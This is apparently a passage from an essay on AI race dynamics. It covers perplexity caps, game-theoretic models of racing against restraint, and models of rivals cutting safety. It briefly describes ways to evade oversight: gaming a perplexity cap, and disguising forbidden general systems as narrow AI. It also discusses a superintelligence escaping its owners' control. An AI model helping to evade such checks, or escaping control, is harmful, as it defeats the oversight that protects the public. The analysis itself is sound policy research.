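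But companies could cheat on this measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns the letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

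Even honest companies could keep improving their models under a cap on perplexity, because perplexity measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that score about the same on prediction. On an index of capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov uses models that anyone can download to estimate that capability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as at the frontier. At that rate, two years of progress would take nearly four under a cap. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models. Larsen and colleagues think that existing models may already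 be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

A cap might also lead to a burst of progress later. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them, and if the cap failed, a company could apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a temporary limit does harm only if this burst outweighs the time gained. They would also like to limit research on training methods. Their reply makes sense for a pause, but a cap that still allows half of all progress would hardly support a plan to do without superintelligence for centuries.

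The ceiling could also move for other reasons. OpenAI wants to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Enhancing human intelligence would then raise the ceiling for machines. The proposal doesn't specify an initial limit or who would check compliance, which is a problem for any ceiling that applies to rivals.

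Somebody might also disguise a forbidden system as a permitted one. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which people secretly use general systems in public services by passing them off as narrow AI. The disguise limits what the systems can do, because anything superhuman in many fields at once would attract attention. This limit offers some protection, but only while the systems' owners want to stay hidden.

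### A superintelligence built by somebody else

Vaccines and arms treaties would be of little use against a hostile superintelligence, because it would be better at finding weak points in people's defences than people are at fixing them. People who want to build superintelligence for protection can therefore argue that only another superintelligence could stop a hostile one, and that a country that chooses not to build its own puts itself at the mercy of any country that has one.

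The argument that only a superintelligence could stop a hostile superintelligence is much more convincing once the hostile one exists than before. While it is being built, its builders are ordinary people who need many chips and a lot of electricity, and other people can find and stop them. Even a finished superintelligence might begin with few factories, weapons or computers of its own, though there is no guarantee that this would last.

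Suppose that one country is deciding whether to build. Let a be the chance that a rival builds a superintelligence if the country abstains, and d the chance that the rival's machine then causes an existential catastrophe. Let p be the chance that the country's own machine causes one. Suppose also, generously, that a successful machine of its own would always stop the rival's. Building then gives humanity the better chance when

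p < a × d.

If a is 50 percent and d is 40 percent, building first lowers the overall risk only if p, the risk from the country's own machine, is below 20 percent. If both countries use the same methods and misalignment is the only danger, p equals d. Building first then gains nothing even if the rival is certain to build, and makes things worse if the rival might not. Building is justified only if the country is better at alignment than its rival, or if the danger includes what the rival's rulers would do with an obedient machine.

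If nobody else would build a superintelligence, a is zero and this reason for building one disappears. Anyone who defends the survival claim this way therefore also needs the part of the competition claim that says rivals cannot be relied on to hold back. The same rivalry may make the country's own machine more dangerous. Suppose the rival is certain to build and d is 40 percent. If p is 20 percent with proper care, building is the better choice. If haste raises p to 45 percent, abstaining is better, although the rival's machine would still bring a 40 percent risk of catastrophe.

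## Whether a rival's project leaves no choice but to build

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was sure that if one country held back from building superintelligence, another would build it. He used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress. He argued that progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. In his view, every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

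Vinge thought competition would also defeat attempts to make superintelligence safe. Built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and rivals would choose the more capable one. He quoted Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion and complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Five years after Vinge's paper, Good also blamed competition for making such machines uncontrollable.

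The argument is convincing for most advances in automation, since a better targeting system or trading program helps whoever owns it. It is weaker for a superhuman machine. Vinge also believed that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, and a machine that serves nobody gives its builder no advantage. A government that agreed with him on both points would have no reason to want to build one first. It might still do so by accident, if each step gave it an advantage and nobody knew which step was the last safe one.

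### The case for a national race

Aschenbrenner applies the argument to the United States and China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will dominate everyone else militarily. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a 20-to-30-year technological lead and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

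Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least as much as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. If the intelligence explosion is very fast, he thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. He expects that the leader could disarm even a nuclear power by tracking its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and shooting down any it still launched.

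He also thought China could catch up. It was behind in 2024, but in the previous decade it had added about as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought it could easily steal American algorithms.

His objection to a treaty is more careful than Vinge's. The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a country that secretly built a few more would have gained little. In a world with no warheads, a few hidden ones would be overwhelming. If a lead of months in AI is decisive, an agreement to stop carries the same risk, and each side has to fear that the other will break it first.

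U.S. officials soon took up the idea. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. By September 2026 President Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report.

### Two games

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

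| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because a country that believes its rival's promise does best by breaking its own.

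Now swap the 3 and the 4, so that a country prefers mutual restraint to being the only one that races.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

The best choice now depends on what the rival is likely to do. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so restraint is better when q is more than 50 percent. Two countries can therefore hold back indefinitely if they trust each other, but without that trust they will race even if neither wants to.

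In both tables, being left behind is the worst outcome, and racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a country would rather build superintelligence alone than have nobody build it. Much of Aschenbrenner's essay describes how terrible it would be to lose, but even if he is right, that doesn't show that a country has this preference.

### The chance of losing control

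Whether a rival's project forces a country to build superintelligence depends mostly on how likely the winner is to lose control of it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, examines this with a simple model. A country that wins and keeps control gains W, and its rival loses W. The winner loses control with probability p, in which case both countries lose D. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, nothing changes.

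A country that races alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. That is worse than mutual restraint, which is worth zero, when

p > W / (W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the risk of catastrophe reaches 10 percent. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, this happens at 1 percent.

The same assumptions show how much trust restraint requires. Racing gains a country (1 − p)W whatever the rival does, because it either wins a prize that nobody was contesting or gets an even chance against a rival that would otherwise have won. It adds the expected loss pD only if the rival would have held back, since otherwise somebody is already running that risk. Holding back is therefore better when

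q × p × D > (1 − p) × W.

The table gives the lowest chance of the rival's restraint at which a country should hold back.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Catastrophe as bad as winning is good | 9 times as bad | 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Always race | Always race | 49% |
| 5% | Always race | Always race | 19% |
| 20% | Always race | 44% | 4% |
| 60% | 67% | 7% | Under 1% |

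People who disagree about racing to build superintelligence may disagree more about the technical risk than about China. Two people with the same opinion of the Chinese government can reach opposite conclusions if one puts that risk at 2 percent and the other at 20 percent.

In the model, losing to the rival is exactly as bad as winning is good. Making defeat worse doesn't change the boundary between the two games, but a country must then be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. With a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the country needs to be 44 percent confident. If its leaders consider foreign domination as bad as the catastrophe, they need to be 80 percent confident. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might reason this way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control,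 as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Another simplification makes racing look better than it is. The model uses the same p whether one country races or two, but a contested race probably leaves less time for safety. Suppose that catastrophe is again nine times as bad as winning is good, and that a lone racer runs a 15 percent risk of losing control. If a second racer raises that risk to 25 percent, a country does better to hold back whatever its rival does, so the situation is neither of the two games.

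Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, wrote *AI Is Not an Arms Race* for *Time* in 2023. She argues that somebody can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but in this one "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint too, and less carefully, but even a careful sprinter adds to the strain on the ice.

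Grace lists the facts that determine whether rushing makes sense, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect the others, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. In a 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, she found that nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, if people built high-level machine intelligence. The survey shows that many researchers don't think p is negligible, though it doesn't measure p.

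In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines cities racing to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or soldiers. The cities' hurry doesn't show that getting a horse inside first is in anyone's interest. Companies may also hurry for reasons of their own. Grace notes that investors may care very much whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it hardly matters to most people.

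Some researchers still call the race a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. In the model, both are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, both may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. This agrees with Grace more than the title suggests. The model assumes that one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, so it can show only whether they would go more slowly, not whether both could abstain.

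### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence and argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this, capability has to jump very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the system has to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, care above all about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean, since a state that didn't understand would have no reason to race.

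If both assumptions are true, a race could lead to war, because a rational rival would consider attacking before the machine was finished. The attack might be limited to data centres and chip factories, and might use hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. Starting a war with a nuclear power is extremely dangerous, but the rival may think waiting is worse. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

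They consider three ways the leader might avoid an attack by its rival, and reject each. The rival might not know what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The leader might keep its project secret, but data centres, power use and supply chains are hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might not attack because it expects to win, but that requires a contest so close that nobody has time for safety. If the rival's spies can copy the machine, the leader loses its lead, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

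A race also increases the danger of losing control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, loss of control becomes both more likely and more harmful. A machine able to defeat every rival army could also defeat its owner's. The sudden leap in capability that creates the advantage would also leave engineers almost no time to check whether their methods of control still work.

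Even if the United States won the race with a machine that obeyed perfectly, it could lose the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect. The few people in charge of the machine would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because the builders have to work quickly and in secret, without public oversight.

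Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the country that held back, but that contradicts their text.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore be good enough to justify restraint.

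The argument works best against a country that wants superintelligence only for protection. Such a country gains little from dominating a rival that isn't threatening it, so W is small and even a modest risk makes restraint preferable. Katzke and Futerman assume that states have this motive. But the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), and W is much larger for a government that wants dominance. The danger of concentrated power may not deter such a government either, since the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain that power.

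The danger of war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The skepticism that makes governments less likely to start a war over superintelligence also makes them less likely to negotiate about it.

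### Changing the rival's choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate. Then they raise mutual restraint to 5 because of what countries could achieve by cooperating. In the resulting trust dilemma, restraint is better if the chance that the rival will hold back is more than one-third.

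Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously, but the order depends on that last change. Before that change, racing alone and mutual restraint both score 3, and racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, so a country never does worse by racing. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much good cooperation would do, which is hard to know in advance. But they could also have strengthened their case by lowering the score for racing alone, since a country that does so may lose control of its machine too, and by raising the score for being left behind, which is better than 0 if the winner can't dominate.

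They doubt that the winner could dominate, for several reasons. Dominance may require being many steps ahead, and a follower can steal the leader's models. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-funded state hackers. A rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a big enough lead, but it would also make any government less likely to keep control of the result.

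They also argue that solving alignment would not make a race safe. A tyrant could still use an obedient machine, a rival could be frightened into war, or the machine's owners could gradually hand over decisions to it because they had to keep up. People have to deal with these dangers through laws and agreements, which can be made only so quickly. Speed also makes alignment harder, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

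Their most useful argument is that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. The tables treat the two choices as independent, but a government that sees its rival racing will be more inclined to race. Go back to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose that the rival holds back with probability q₁ if it sees restraint and q₀ if it sees racing. Restraint is then worth 3q₁ and racing 1 + 3q₀, so restraint is better when

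q₁ − q₀ > 1/3.

If a rival is 80 percent likely to hold back when a country shows restraint, but only 40 percent likely otherwise, restraint is the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. This requires the rival to see what the country is doing and have time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think any country is certain to race, so they take no position on what to do if a rival were. Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) similarly argues that talk of a contest between "us" and "them" wins support from the American government but also gives China a reason to join in.

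### Replies in favour of racing

Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and if its enemy fires first, it can fire back. But building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, and a country that didn't build one has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

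The figure of 50 percent is right only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and almost everyone would rate human extinction as worse than that. Ash's point about retaliation is much stronger. A country that keeps an agreement on superintelligence while its rival secretly breaks it may never get a chance to retaliate. The situation is still a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but each side needs to detect cheating before the other finishes building the machine. A later section covers whether inspectors could do that.

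Others think the prize is larger than critics allow. One reader of the same essay suggested that victory could bring control of the reachable universe's resources, and that a leader might hope to escape old age, like the people in Bostrom's models. If winning is as good as extinction is bad, a leader does better by racing alone than by mutual restraint whenever the risk of extinction is below 50 percent. Such a leader would be gambling with everybody else's life, but the model describes what leaders will do, and some might reason this way.

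Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the argument, familiar from Bostrom's models, that alignment researchers need very capable systems to study. That is a reason to build such systems at some point, but not to build them before China does. Two countries that moved forward together could study the same systems.

Besides racing or holding back, a country could sabotage its rival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that in a simple game between the United States and China, both sides sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring more economic growth. A country could also try to limit the harm from losing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to prioritise resilience and ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI takes. If such defences worked, they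 would make restraint safer without requiring more trust, but they would be of little use if superintelligence were as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects.

### Whether China is racing

In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders understood what was at stake with superintelligence. He didn't claim that China was already racing to build it. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". Its public statements and behaviour don't suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence before the United States.

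Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed similar signs a year earlier. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the best models. Countries racing for military supremacy would be unlikely to allow that. Both papers rely heavily on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studied the rhetoric and the evidence on investment and concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have inside knowledge and an interest in policies that favour them. Such groups have exaggerated foreign threats before.

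The United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds that looser controls and commercial deals differ from the security response he expected. His predictions about computing and energy have been more accurate.

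NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Xi Jinping has since mentioned in a speech the danger of losing control of AI. A leader who worries about that may be more willing to negotiate, but he has also begun to take powerful AI seriously, which Aschenbrenner thought would start the race.

Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that the necessary data centres are very hard to hide, the lack of visible signs is fairly good evidence that China has no huge programme now. It is much weaker evidence about next year, because a government's aims can change more quickly than power stations can be built.

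The best reply to this is that China's aims may not matter much. Its companies can stay close behind by training on the outputs of American models, stealing the models or doing good research. If the United States stopped, they might go on to build superintelligence for ordinary commercial reasons, even without a national plan to win. The more they had relied on copying, the longer this would take, because they would have no new American models to copy. The evidence suggests that China hasn't yet committed itself to a race, but it doesn't show that China would stop if the United States did.

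### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the model for the Commission's proposal, was a race against a rival that had largely dropped out. The fear behind it was reasonable. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. But in early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists continued with a small reactor programme. The United States Army set up the Manhattan Project that summer.

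The Allies learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb only in November 1944, when American investigators found German papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left the project because its purpose was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. They tested the bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the United States used it against Japan. By then Soviet spies had passed on much of the design. The effort to beat Germany, which wasn't racing, had helped start a race with the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

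The Allies had good reason not to hold back in 1942. They were at war with a government that would certainly have used a bomb, and they had no good way to check what it was doing. Governments today can see far more of China's AI industry than the Allies could see of German physics. The Allies' experience is a better warning about what happens after a race has begun, since their project continued with little difficulty after they discovered that the rival project didn't exist.

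The bomb was also much less likely to destroy its makers. Some of the project's physicists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. According to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, he would have stopped the work if the risk had been above about three in a million, and the calculations put the risk slightly lower. At three in a million, mutual restraint would be better than building the bomb alone only if catastrophe were more than 300,000 times as bad as winning is good. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run companies building advanced AI, have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, catastrophe would only have to be more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

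## Why rivals cut safety: the race model worked through

A government or company that decides to race still has to decide how careful to be. The payoff tables for two rivals leave this out because they only let each rival race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as something a team can trade for a better chance of finishing first. The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, and many later models build on it or depart from it.

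### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

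A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. This means the team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which makes up for the largest possible gap in capability if μ is 1, but only a tenth of that gap if μ is 10.

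Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Under this assumption, the teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

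If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε, and it overtakes its best rival if that rival was less than ε ahead. The chance of this is ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ.

The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins. Since it wins with probability 1/n, the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

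es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If this value is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The formula comes from the paper. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half and run a 50 percent risk of disaster. Five teams each choose one fifth and run an 80 percent risk. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by just as much as before. With μ at 2, two teams run no risk, but five still run a 60 percent risk. Halving the enmity, e, has the same effect as doubling μ.

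### When teams know how strong they are

If a team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', its equilibrium safety level is

s = x / (ne − e + 1),

again capped at 1. With two teams and full enmity, this is x/2. Strong teams can afford to be careful, while weak teams gamble because they will probably lose otherwise.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. The leader can choose a safety level up to Δ higher than the runner-up's and still win. The runner-up could beat a leader at safety level s by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gives up when s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, and the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is

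s = Δ/e.

With full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A leader only 0.1 ahead runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

The paper's formulas give these average risks when e is 1:

| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
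| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because some teams learn from it that they need to gamble on safety. With two teams and μ at 2, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning and won't risk losing that to an accident. A team that learns it is weak has much less to lose. But it can win only if its rivals are weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. When everybody's capability is public, any close contest can lead teams to cut safety, even if both are strong, and close contests are more common than contests between weak teams. With two teams and μ at 10, the risk is 1.3 percent if teams know only their own capability and 9.7 percent if they know both.

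Secrecy doesn't always lower the risk. If enmity is only one half and μ is 1, the risk with two teams is 56 percent when each knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. They suggest merging teams, reducing enmity through shared technology and joint projects, and favouring research approaches in which carelessness brings little advantage.

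### Adding luck

The highest score always wins in this model, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore give the state with the lower score some chance of winning. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 2, 73 percent when m is 10 and over 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the model approaches the original.

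The effect on safety is easiest to see for two states that know they are equally capable. Cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, so the gain is ε × esm/4 and the cost is ε/2. The equilibrium is

s = 2/(em).

With full enmity, both states choose complete safety when m is 2 or less, 50 percent safety when m is 4, and 20 percent when m is 10. If luck played no part in the race, they would drop every precaution. The danger of a close race therefore depends on how reliably a small advantage decides it, which nobody has measured for superintelligence.

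Luck also changes the effect of information. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving how many it had, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By the time the Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the real Soviet number might have prevented the build-up. The example shows how a false belief can drive competition, but it doesn't test whether competitors cut safety, because the race was to build more missiles.

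They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states' tests are equally dangerous, each state's precautions remove only half as much of the danger it faces, so it has less reason to take them. With no luck, no information, and μ and e both equal to 1, safety falls from 50 to 25 percent. This matters for AI because a developer that loses the race may still build dangerous systems along the way.

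### When carelessness spreads

The teams in these models calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models developers who copy whoever is doing well. In its simulations, 100 developers race in pairs through W steps towards a prize B. A careless developer works v times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability p of losing everything it has gained in a setback.

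Suppose the prize is worth far more than anything developers earn on the way. Two careful developers share it after W steps, so each earns B/(2W) per step. Two careless developers finish v times as fast and each earn (1 − p) × vB/(2W) on average. Both are better off being careful when

p > 1 − 1/v.

When a careless developer meets a careful one, it takes the whole prize and earns (1 − p) × vB/W, while the careful one gets nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, being careful pays better only when

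p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, carelessness spreads even though all developers would do better if all were careful. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps in this range. Above 78 percent, developers become careful without regulation. Below 33 percent, carelessness gives developers a higher average income, so rules against it would make them worse off.

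A setback in the model destroys only the developers' gains, so the 33 percent figure should not be read as an acceptable risk of extinction. Han and colleagues report the same limits when other developers share the setback, but that version still doesn't count harm to people outside the race.

The model also includes developers who start carefully and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race this strategy doesn't help, because a careless rival's head start on the first step is enough to win the prize. In a long race, where the income from each step matters more than the final prize, careful developers and copiers take over, even at some risk levels where carelessness would spread in a short race.

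### Rivals who can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits.

Suppose that a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profit by 20 percent a year, that its rival's progress lowers it by 10 percent, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms slow to the safe pace, each gives up half of its net growth, or 5 percent a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of 20 percent, or 10 percent a year. If racing carries a constant yearly hazard, there are three cases:

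- Below 5 percent, firms that start level at the edge of safety can't sustain the safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and the safe pace are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 10 percent, the safe pace remains an equilibrium but permanent racing does not, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

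Both firms can keep to the safe pace if each expects the other to respond to any breach by racing forever. This is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle case, the safe pace may last only if firms reveal new models soon enough.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outweighs the profit from further progress, both stop before disaster is certain. If the firms are slow to learn that the other has stopped, or distrust each other, they may race until disaster occurs.

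Their numerical example shows how much trust the firms need. Racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. If news of a stop takes two units to arrive, their formulas imply that both firms race to certain disaster when each sees less than about a 9 percent chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. If both are in fact willing, they are unlikely to race forever when each puts that chance above about 17 percent. At 50 percent, the probability that they race forever is below 5 percent. These thresholds are low because racing in the example is extremely dangerous and both firms know it. Firms that thought the hazard was smaller than the gain from further progress would have no reason to stop.

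### How much competition speeds up AI companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) returns to the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan used to study pauses, but with three competing companies. It treats the scenario's assumed 18 months of development and 75 percent risk of catastrophe as the result of a race. If the companies instead followed a common rule that served their joint interest, the same stage of development would take 69 months and carry a 4.1 percent risk.

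In this model, a company hurries because it wants the prize and because it bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan finds that the contest for the prize explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. But he sets the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

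In Gan's model, if one company alone slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. If the companies keep racing, making each devote 25 percent of its computing to safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, such an agreement doesn't slow the race.

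*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when more companies share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed and less into safety. In a large enough market, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers could therefore make development safer in some circumstances, but they would also concentrate power.

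### Agreements, shared harm and useful safety

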